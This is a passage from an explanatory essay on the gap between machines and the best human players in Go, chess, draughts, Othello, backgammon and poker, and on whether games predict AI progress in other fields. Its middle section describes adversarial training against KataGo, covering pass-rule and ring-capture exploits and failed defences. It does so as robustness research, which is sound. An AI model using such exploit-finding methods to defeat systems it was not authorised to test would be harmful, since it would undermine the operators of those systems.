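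The margins are slightly more informative than the results. When professionals beat FineArt at two stones, they usually win by half a point or a point and a half, and Morse doubts that anyone had ever won by 11.5. Shin gave up only seven points in that game, about the value of komi. Taken literally, this means he could have kept an even game close if KataGo had given up its komi. Morse made this calculation but said he didn't believe the result. One reason for doubt is that Shin could safely simplify only because he was so far ahead.

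The match also helps to test the ratings of Go programs. AlphaGo Zero's rating was about 1,500 points above Ke Jie's. A handicap stone is worth 230 to 370 points among strong amateurs and strong programs, so cancelling that lead would take at least four stones. KataGo is probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero, yet with two stones Shin beat it twice, and other professionals win about one game in ten. Ratings from games between programs evidently exaggerate the programs' lead over people, unless a stone is worth far more at this level than anyone has measured.

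The sponsors plan to hold a match every year and may raise KataGo's settings for the next one. Shin said after his match he would like to try from a less favourable position, according to the Korean business daily 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). A series of such matches would measure the gap much better than a single match.

### Draughts and Othello

In a few games, people know exactly where the ceiling is. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that English draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Hiroki Takizawa of the Japanese company Preferred Networks proved the same for Othello in 2023.

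Both games are *weakly solved*, which means that somebody has worked out a strategy that guarantees the best possible result from the starting position. To *strongly solve* them, somebody would have to work out the best play from every legal position. That would take far more work, since draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions and Othello about 10²⁸.

A weak solution is easier because it can leave out most positions. To prove that Black can at least draw, a program needs only one good move for Black in each position, but it must answer every reply by White. Suppose each side always has ten legal moves. Eight half-moves then give 100 million possible sequences, but a proof for Black has to cover only 10,000 of them, because White chooses four times. A second proof of the same size shows that White can also at least draw, so the game is a draw.

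Schaeffer's group also worked backwards from the end of the game. Their programs started with finished positions, then found every position one move earlier that led to a known result, and so on. This gave them the result of perfect play for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. A search from the start of the game then had to reach only those positions. The project began in 1989 and took 18 years, with dozens of computers running for much of that time. Takizawa, who had no such results for Othello, searched forward to positions with 36 empty squares and had a strong Othello program play those out to the end.

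A perfect draughts program can't lose, but it wouldn't often beat the best people either. Marion Tinsley, the champion whose last match against Chinook was cut short by illness, lost fewer than ten serious games in his last 45 years. When he played an earlier version of Chinook in 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. He played so close to perfectly that a program could hardly play better.

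Othello is also a draw with perfect play, yet Logistello beat the world champion Takeshi Murakami 6–0 in 1997. Murakami was evidently much further from perfect play than Tinsley. How large a machine's lead can be depends on how many mistakes the best people still make, not on the proved result of the game.

A weak solution isn't necessarily the best way to beat people. It only has to keep the draw, so it may miss a win when an opponent blunders. Leela's odds versions instead take risks to win, since some of the moves that give people the most trouble would fail against a perfect opponent.

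### How draws hide strength in chess

Nobody has solved chess, and the methods that solved draughts are unlikely to work for it. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If they are right, engines will draw more of their games as they improve, and the gaps between their ratings will shrink.

Suppose one engine wins nine out of every ten games that don't end in a draw. The size of its rating lead depends on how often the two sides draw:

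| Share of games drawn | Stronger engine's score | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 263 |
| 50% | 70% | 147 |
| 90% | 54% | 28 |
| 98% | 50.8% | 6 |

In every row the stronger engine is nine times as likely to win as to lose. Its lead nearly disappears because each engine gets half a point for a draw.

This explains much of the difference between the 178-point gain that Stockfish's developers reported from version 14 to 18, using lopsided openings, and the 71-point gain that Computer Chess Index found in longer games. The lower figure averages about 18 points per main release, so a new version should beat the last by only about 52.6 to 47.4 over 100 games.

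Draws also limit how much higher the ratings can go. A perfect player that beat today's best engine in one game out of 20 and drew the rest would be rated only 17 points higher. Nobody knows how often a perfect player would win, but an engine that can draw nearly every game against any opponent can't gain much more on a rating scale based on balanced openings.

The lead over people can still grow. Leela's odds versions have improved quickly even though standard ratings have hardly moved, and the Leela Chess Zero team expects that to continue. When the project began, about two years before the Jerusalem event, its members would not have expected Leela to beat grandmasters easily without a rook. The recent progress at rook odds came from changes to the search, while the network was already a year old.

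### How close is KataGo to perfect play?

Morse thinks a perfect player would beat KataGo by less than one full stone, or about 14 points, and probably by no more than komi, which is seven or eight points. His main evidence is that top programs can barely beat each other. In human games, the expected score swings as the players make mistakes. When KataGo plays itself, most of the errors he sees lose around a tenth of a point.

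If he is right, Shin himself is not very far from perfect play. Two stones are worth about 18 points, and 14 more makes 32, about the value of a three-stone handicap. This matches an old saying among Go players that a top professional would need three stones against God. However, the calculation rests on one teacher's estimate and a three-game match.

Evidence from games between programs can be misleading, because two programs with the same blind spot will have a close game however badly they both play the position. This happened in Awari, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. When Awari was solved in 2002, researchers found that the top programs, Marvin and Softwari, which they had assumed were almost perfect, chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, respectively (Husna and Müller, 2025, *Analysing KATAGO*).

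Husna and Müller tested KataGo against perfect play by comparing its choices with those of an exact solver on 22 endgame puzzles from a mathematics book. In each puzzle, White moves first and can win by half a point. Nobody can solve a full game of Go, but near the end the board often splits into small separate areas, and a program can calculate the exact value of each.

With a strong network and a search of 100 positions, KataGo found a winning move in about 74% of the puzzles. Without search, it found one in 58%. More search improved the results at first, then made them worse, and KataGo failed to solve some puzzles even after searching more than 200,000 positions. In one case it found a winning move after a short search but switched to a losing move when it searched longer. In matches against the solver that started from a larger set of easier endgames, it kept the win 90.8% of the time.

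These results fit Morse's estimate better than they may seem to. The puzzles are winnable by only half a point, so a one-point error is enough to lose one. Many of KataGo's mistakes were this small, such as capturing a few stones when another move was worth slightly more. The test shows that KataGo makes mistakes in positions where perfect play is known, but provides no evidence that they are large. It also does not cover the opening or the middle of the game, where larger errors could go unnoticed.

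The study also shows that a self-play rating is a poor measure of how far a program is from perfect play. Husna and Müller tested a second, weaker network whose self-play rating was 7,098, compared with 13,489 for the strong one. Read literally, that gap means the weaker network would win one game in 10¹⁶. But on 126 endgame positions, with the same short search, the weaker network chose a correct move 84% of the time and the stronger one 98%.

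Chess allows a similar test because complete tables exist for positions with seven or fewer pieces. In earlier work that Husna and Müller cite, Leela's strongest network failed in some difficult five-piece endgames, even with a deep search.

### Luck in backgammon and poker

Luck in dice and card games also makes a lead harder to see. Even a perfect backgammon player will lose many games to a strong opponent who rolls better. A player who wins 55% of games is only 35 Elo points ahead, and it takes about 400 games to reliably distinguish that record from luck.

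In 1993 the program TD-Gammon played 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, and lost by one point overall. With the doubling cube, which lets players raise the stakes, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about three points. Over 40 games the standard deviation is about 19 points (3 × √40), so either side could have had a large advantage despite the one-point result. Confirming an advantage of a tenth of a point per game would take about 3,600 games. Backgammon players therefore judge skill more by the errors a strong program finds in each player's moves than by match results.

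In 2017, the poker program Libratus beat four professionals by an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets made before the cards are dealt.) The results of single hands vary far more than that, with a typical standard deviation of 15 big blinds, so a player with Libratus's advantage would still be behind after 1,000 hands more than a third of the time. This is why the match ran to 120,000 hands.

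Programs have practically reached the ceiling in two-player limit poker. Michael Bowling and colleagues, who built the program Cepheus, calculated in 2015 that even an opponent who knew its strategy perfectly could win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it on average. A person who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands, which would hardly be enough to show that they had an advantage of this size.

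An unbeatable poker strategy doesn't rely on its opponents' mistakes, so it wins less from a bad player than a strategy aimed at that player's habits would. Lantz therefore says that somebody who plays perfectly against a drunk tourist is playing badly.

A machine's lead therefore depends on how far the best people are from the best possible result, as well as on how good the machine is. Tinsley left almost no room for improvement at draughts, while the best blitz chess players leave more than a rook's worth. In arithmetic, a machine can be only slightly more accurate than the best people on a single sum, but it can be much faster. A narrow lead may mean that a machine has only just caught up with people, or that both are close to the best possible result.

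## Can people still beat the machines, or add anything to them?

By early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had beaten a bot running KataGo after giving it nine handicap stones. Without a handicap, he won more than 90% of his games against it. A professional given nine stones would almost never lose to any person or program.

Pelrine beat KataGo with a trick he had learned from a program that he and other researchers had built to find KataGo's weaknesses. He wasn't better than KataGo at Go in general.

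### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues, including Pelrine, describe the program, which they call an *adversary*, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. In self-play both sides keep learning, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside.

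The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it on to later versions, and then to versions that searched more.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It took one corner and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's much larger area. A human opponent would treat those stones as dead, but under the computer rules KataGo was using, they stayed on the board and kept the area around them from counting as KataGo's territory. KataGo passed anyway and lost. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It stopped working once the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change. According to *Champion Model Is No Go*, a newsletter article on the 2022 version of the research, a novice who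 had taken up Go for the project could beat this adversary.

A second adversary, trained against the corrected KataGo, found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. A person can see that the ring is in danger, but KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole ring.

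| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best people when it searches 4,096 positions per move. More search helps, but searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, so it is not a practical solution.

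By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 points above it. Yet amateurs easily beat the adversary. No rating list can represent this cycle, in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. People did better by adapting the ring attack to each opponent. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, and others have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

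### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. But after more training against the improved network, it won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one of these, they spent nine rounds training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the updated KataGo. KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary it had practised on, but it had trouble with the next one.

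The other defence was a different kind of network. KataGo's network combined information from neighbouring points. KataGo's author had suggested that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group would survive, and that this rule failed on large groups. Tseng and colleagues replaced the network with a *transformer*, the kind that chatbots use, which can compare distant points directly. With enough search, their program played at about the level of the best human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

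| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, May 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
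| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones that it could have kept. It then needs to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move. The mistake is strange because the network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

Every defence failed against a newly trained attacker, but the attacks did become harder. One adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round version of KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any known attack took little computation, but finding new attacks to practise on took 18 times as much as the defence in the nine-round experiment.

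Since the transformer had the same weakness, the researchers suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that misjudges rings can't attack them properly, and neither can the copy it trains against. Neither side is punished for building a ring, so the error can persist through millions of games.

Tseng and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the version they published in 2025, that none of the defences withstands an attacker who can adapt. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024. KataGo has kept training since then and now also supports transformers, so the win rates in the table may no longer apply to it. The transformer result gives little reason to expect the new networks to be immune.

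### Average strength and worst-case strength

A rating measures how well a program does on average against the opponents it meets, nearly all of whom are trying to play good Go. It doesn't measure worst-case strength, which is how well the program does against the opponent best at beating that particular one. The research centre CHAI notes in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* that a program can be better than top professionals in most situations but worse than an amateur in some.

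The developers of the poker program Cepheus calculated that even a perfect opponent could win almost nothing from it. Nobody can do that calculation for a Go program, so researchers can only look for ways to beat it, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

KataGo is far better than the best people when both sides play ordinary Go, which is what most people mean by calling it "superhuman". A forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, argues that the word doesn't fit because of the ring attack. That seems too strong, but the post is right that "better than any person" shouldn't be taken to cover every opponent and every style of play.

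People have blind spots too, but they can fix them faster. A professional who lost a large ring would watch for rings in the next game, while KataGo's network stays the same until its developers release another. Tseng and colleagues suggest building programs that learn from an attacker during an attack.

People needed a machine to find the ring attack, which limits its value as a way to keep up with machines. Professionals had studied with KataGo for about three years by then, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used either weakness before.

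### Chess teams of people and computers

After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov proposed *Advanced Chess*, in which each player could consult a computer during the game. He tried it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, and the match ended 3–3. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. Kasparov later wrote that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. The match couldn't show whether a person with a computer was better than a computer alone, because no computer played alone.

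A 2005 *freestyle* tournament on the website Playchess was a better test, because any combination of people and computers could enter. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, American amateurs rated about 1700 and 1400, won it with three ordinary computers and several engines, beating teams that included grandmasters. Hydra, which easily beat Michael Adams the same summer, entered without a human partner and did not reach the final.

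Kasparov concluded that a good working method mattered more than strength at chess. Engines of the time had different weaknesses, and a person could notice when the engines disagreed, give difficult positions more time and decide which engine to trust. Human computers had once worked with desk calculators in a similar way, until electronic machines could carry out all the steps.

Teams may still have had an edge in 2014, when they won 53 games in a freestyle event and engines playing alone won 42. If each of the 95 wins had been equally likely to go to either group, the teams would have done at least this well about 15% of the time. The totals also mean little unless both groups played about the same number of games against similar opposition.

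Teams of people and engines probably began beating engines alone by 2005 and stopped some time in the 2010s, but the evidence is poor. It comes from a few online tournaments where many teams had several engines and plenty of computing power, so some of their advantage over a single engine may have come from the extra machines. A fair test would give both sides the same hardware and engines and let a person intervene on only one side.

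### Correspondence chess

Players in the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) may use engines and have an average of five days for each move. If people can still improve on an engine's choices, they should be able to do it in these games.

Correspondence chess players now draw almost every game. A poster in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 126 draws and no wins in the 33rd world championship final, which began in 2022. The next final had produced 13 draws and no wins when the poster wrote. A 2024 candidates' event, one stage below the final, had 136 draws and one decisive game.

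None of the 126 games had a winner, so the true share of decisive games in such a final is probably below 2.4%. At that rate, one person can gain very little by guiding an engine better than another.

Still, the draws don't prove that people contribute nothing. Every player in these events has an engine, so the results compare human-engine teams with each other, not with engines playing alone. If chess is a draw with perfect play, two teams that play nearly perfectly will draw whether or not the people help.

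The thread's users disagreed about whether people can still add anything to engines. One maintained that human guidance is essential in the opening, where a move's consequences may lie further ahead than an engine can search. He pointed to decisive games in lower events as evidence that players can still outdo each other. Another user checked one of these games and found that the losing side had played a move that worsened its position by the equivalent of six pawns. Even Lichess's weak browser engine rejected the move at once. The first user said the one loss in the candidates' event also came from a large blunder, a move that wasn't among the engine's top five.

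In these two games, the person seems to have made the result worse. Two examples from a forum argument don't show how often this happens, and nobody would notice a small improvement if the game was still a draw. One user suggested entering an ICCF event and playing whatever Stockfish chose after three minutes. He expected this to draw every game, but didn't know anyone willing to make the effort.

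### Are Go professionals playing better?

People can also learn from programs and then play without them. Lee Sedol said after his match that AlphaGo had made him question whether the moves he knew were right. Strong Go programs became available to the public in 2017, and professionals soon began to study with them.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, looking only at the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, KataGo chose its own alternative and estimated the chance of winning after both choices. The professional's move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the professional's gave 52%, the professional's move scored 97.

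The average score hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Games also began to differ from all previous games in the database at an earlier point in play, so players seemed to be trying more new ideas.

New moves also got better. In the following table, a "new" move is the first in a game to produce a sequence nobody had played before. The figures compare move quality, measured in percentage points of winning chances, with that of an ordinary move before the programs arrived.

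| | Before strong programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before the programs, a new move was on average 0.61 points worse than an ordinary one. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.1.

An ordinary gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to about 18 percentage points over the first 60 moves, since each player makes 30 of them. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale reports that lowering komi from 7.5 to 6.5 on an empty board cuts White's estimated chance of winning from 60% to 44%. One point on the board is thus worth roughly 16 percentage points early in the game. By that measure, the professionals' improvement over the first 60 moves is worth only a little more than one point per game, though that can easily decide a close game.

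### Understanding or memory?

Several tests by Shin and colleagues suggest that players did more than memorise the programs' favourite openings. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although almost every game had by then reached a position nobody had seen before. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred moves. Finally, they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as if these had been played before 2016, and human play after that date still looked as novel as it had without them.

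tuesdaybornwhale objects that this misunderstands what Go players memorise. They don't learn whole-board positions, as chess players do. They learn *joseki*, standard sequences for one corner or side, and early in the game these hardly affect each other. Four familiar corners can therefore add up to a board that nobody has seen before. In one of the blogger's own practice games, the position was new to a large database by move 7, but at move 36 both players were still using sequences they knew by heart.

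The same objection applies to the test with KataGo's choices removed. The opening usually offers more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and professionals know many of them, so a player who avoids the program's first choice may still be playing from memory.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found improvement only up to move 60. Games last about 240 moves if nobody resigns, and the blogger tuesdaybornwhale thinks most of the important decisions come after move 60. The blogger concludes that professionals have copied the programs' openings without getting better at the rest of the game.

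The criticism of the memory tests is convincing, but the lack of improvement after move 60 is weaker evidence than it looks. As tuesdaybornwhale points out, mistakes change the winning chances less once one side is well ahead. A player with a 10% chance of winning can't lose 15 percentage points on one move, so the measure could miss a real improvement late in the game. Counting points lost on the board would be a better test.

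Ratings can't settle the question either, because they wouldn't change if all professionals improved equally.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In chess, researchers have tried to teach people a program's ideas directly. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for patterns of activity in AlphaZero's network that were stronger in the lines of play it preferred than in those it rejected. Each pattern was a possible chess concept, but it had no name or explanation.

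To find the useful concepts among the candidates, the researchers taught each one to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions, then checked whether that version played better in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the rest because they fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

One puzzle shows how odd AlphaZero's ideas can be. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could later give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position.

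The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to a Lichess blog post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
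| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 40. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

It is less certain what the grandmasters learned. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and a strong player who had seen a few dozen of its moves might simply start looking for stranger ones, without learning the ideas behind them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level already look for unusual moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have separated the two explanations, but the study didn't include one. Nobody tested whether the grandmasters later won more games, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

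### How professionals train now

羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that Go professionals spend hours a day with programs, and that Shin Jin-seo, who beat KataGo 2–1 with two handicap stones in July 2026, studies with AI for more than ten hours a day. His moves match a program's suggestions 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. These figures aren't comparable with the 40% in the 2023 study, which covered only openings.

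Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that many players and fans find the new openings repetitive. Excerpts from a February 2026 *MIT Technology Review* article, which a user posted in smatovic's forum thread *Article* (2026), suggest that professionals often follow the programs' moves without being able to explain them. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says top players haven't worked out the general principles behind the moves. Kim, a leading player, says studying with AI is more about developing "a gut feeling" than reasoning through each move.

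This fits tuesdaybornwhale's worry about memorising without understanding. The blogger also describes an old acquaintance who reached the top rank on a Go server and credited AI with his improvement, though his games showed that he was using it to cheat in every one. But tuesdaybornwhale knows other players who have clearly learned from the programs, and is trying to work out what they do differently. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, a 2020 study of Go players, suggests that seeing a program's reasoning helps.

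Programs have also made good training easier to get. Women were long shut out of the elite groups in which top male players trained, but with AI they can study at the same level. Digital Watch reports that several have reached the finals of major international tournaments for the first time.

Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, has mixed feelings about AI in Go. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves from an answer key isn't art. But at a demonstration in Seoul in March 2026, he said people were entering "an era of collaboration" with AI and that it could make Go easier to learn. Kim reports in *Can't stop AI in Go* that Lee had also kept playing against programs. He lost even when given a two-stone handicap, and barely won when the program had 20 seconds a move and he had unlimited time.

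## Why might games and arithmetic be poor guides to other tasks?

Many writers treat chess and Go as a preview of what AI will do elsewhere. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Machines reached professional level at arithmetic, chess, Go and several other games.
2. Wherever people kept working on them, the machines went on to a wide lead.
3. The causes, such as faster computers, better software and easy copying, were not peculiar to those tasks.
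4. So machines that reach professional level at other tasks will probably go on to a wide lead there too.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom saw the defeat of human chess players as just the beginning and expected computers to far surpass people at tasks from scientific discovery to military conquest, according to Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that AI progress "won't stop at human-level", as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports. AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness* quotes his example of ability beyond that level, AlphaGo's move 37. He expected the same kind of surprise in many fields.

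In one scenario in Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, AI is still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. Alexander explained that he had also taken his timetable from the history of computer Go, adding fifty years. The blog post *AI Won't Stop at Human Intelligence* puts law, medicine and writing "on the same curve" as computer code.

Some writers draw stronger conclusions from these cases than the four steps support. People designed AlphaGo Zero's training method, and training changed only the numbers in its network. The program never rewrote itself, yet an article in Scientific American used it to make the idea of an AI that keeps rewriting itself seem less far-fetched.

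### Do people remember only the wins?

Deep Blue and AlphaGo are famous because they won, but IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and then failed in clinical medicine, according to Mind Matters' *Are Computers That Win at Chess Smarter Than Geniuses?* In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because machines would obviously do better within five years. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast, which he has since withdrawn.

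If selection explains the pattern, a list of tasks drawn up in advance should include many where machines matched professionals and then stayed level with them for years, despite efforts to improve the machines. Neither Watson nor radiology clearly fits that description. Watson never became as good as a doctor, so its failure is evidence about reaching professional level, not about what happens afterwards. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that radiology is growing because of any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI. He suspects that a job is more than a bundle of tasks.

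The record for games is also fairly complete. Programmers have tried to write programs for most of the popular ones. In StarCraft and Stratego, programs stopped near the level of the best human players because the projects ended.

The games are very similar. Chess, Go, shogi, Othello and draughts all have two players, fixed rules and no hidden information. If those features made the games easy for machines, success at all five is hardly better evidence of how machines will do in medicine than success at one. Poker and arithmetic add some variety, but they also have exact rules and clear results.

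### Practice that is free and exact

The writer George Gilder, quoted in Mind Matters, said that in games, unlike in life, the map is the territory. A program can represent a chessboard completely, so a move that wins in practice also wins in a real game, whereas a model of a patient or a street always leaves something out.

For example, some of Waymo's driverless cars once crowded into a parking lot to wait for passengers and started honking at each other in the middle of the night. A simulator would have revealed the problem only if somebody had thought to include a crowded parking lot. Steve Newman tells the story in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which examines an essay by Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor.

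Practice outside games can also be very slow. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. If each trial took a day, as it might in a laboratory, the same number of trials would take about 13,400 years one at a time, or 13 years with a thousand running at once. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that driverless cars improved through much the same loop as AlphaZero, since better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But for the cars, this process took more than two decades instead of hours.

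If the lack of a good simulator is what matters, programs should do noticeably worse in the field than in tests, and their progress should depend more on the number of real trials than on computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor give one example of worse performance in the field, a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

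The best reply is that a program may not need millions of trials. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, while a language model starts with a large part of what people have written down. Newman also mentions the suggestion that an AI trained heavily on programming might pick up general skills, such as planning, that let it learn other work quickly.

This reply is most convincing for work done entirely on a computer, where trials are easy to run. It is weaker where the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies keep much of what they know secret, and that employees often learn how things work without anyone recording it. New drugs and economic policies also require experiments on people, and societies won't allow millions of those experiments.

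### Knowing who won

Counting the points in a finished game of Go takes a computer almost no time. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that this matters enormously. By his "verifier's law", the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five helpful properties:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
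- checking one takes seconds;
- a computer can check many at once;
- the check rarely gives a misleading result;
- solutions can get better or worse scores, not just a pass or a fail.

Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons of equal size is one problem that has all five properties. Google's AlphaEvolve, a program that proposes solutions and keeps the best, worked on problems of this kind. At the other extreme, Wei imagines a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

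Small improvements are the hardest to check. Stockfish's developers could detect a gain of 1.18 Elo points because volunteers' computers played about 209,000 test games. If a new treatment cured 61% of patients and the old one cured 60%, a trial would need about 37,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. Chess engines improved by adding up hundreds of tiny gains, but no hospital could run trials that large for hundreds of treatments.

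Wei supports his law by noting that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to check. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so this evidence also has a selection problem. A better test is whether, as Wei expects, AI gains a large lead on tasks that are easy to check and little or no lead on similar tasks that aren't.

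People can make some tasks easier to check, however. An answer key lets anyone mark a hard mathematics problem, and a good set of tests lets anyone check a program. In *rethinking verifiability*, Yegon Kim suggests that an AI can benefit from dividing a problem into parts and finding ways to check them as it works.

Another option is to train the checker. In *Heimdall* (2025), researchers trained a model to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems, and it became more accurate when it had more computing power for each judgement. They had to remove problems for which the sample solutions were all right or all wrong, because otherwise the model tended to learn which problems were hard instead of finding the mistakes. The result is encouraging for subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but it doesn't show how to train a checker for diets or economic policy, where nobody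 can say early on which judgements were correct.

### One slow step can hold up a whole job

A chess engine only has to choose moves, while most jobs combine many tasks. Suppose a job takes ten hours and a machine makes eight of them instant. The other two hours remain, so a worker can finish at most five jobs in the time that one used to take. Computer scientists call this *Amdahl's law*, and *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware* applies it to people working with machines. If a machine does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

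1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

| Share of the job the machine does | Speedup if that share is ten times as fast | Speedup if it is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the order of the tasks matters too, because handing work over takes effort. If a machine does the first, third and fifth of five steps, the work changes hands four times, compared with once if the machine does the first three.

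In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers can quickly invert a matrix, a large table of numbers, but people still decide which one to invert.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model in which total output Y depends on the amounts Yᵢ of many tasks:

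Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and if all but one became unlimited, output would equal the amount of the remaining one. According to Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), σ is 0.2. At that value, if four of five equal tasks became unlimited and everyone moved to the fifth, output would rise about 7.5-fold. This exceeds Amdahl's fivefold limit because the unlimited tasks can make up for a little of the scarce one.

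Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950. Making machines better at tasks they already did would have achieved little by itself. The estimate is rough because they used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

Machines could still become vastly superhuman at single tasks, but a huge lead at one task may have little effect on the job that includes it. Where that is happening, we would expect people to finish certain tasks much faster without completing many more projects, and employers to keep hiring for whatever the machines can't do. The growing number of radiologists fits this pattern, though demand for scans could also explain it.

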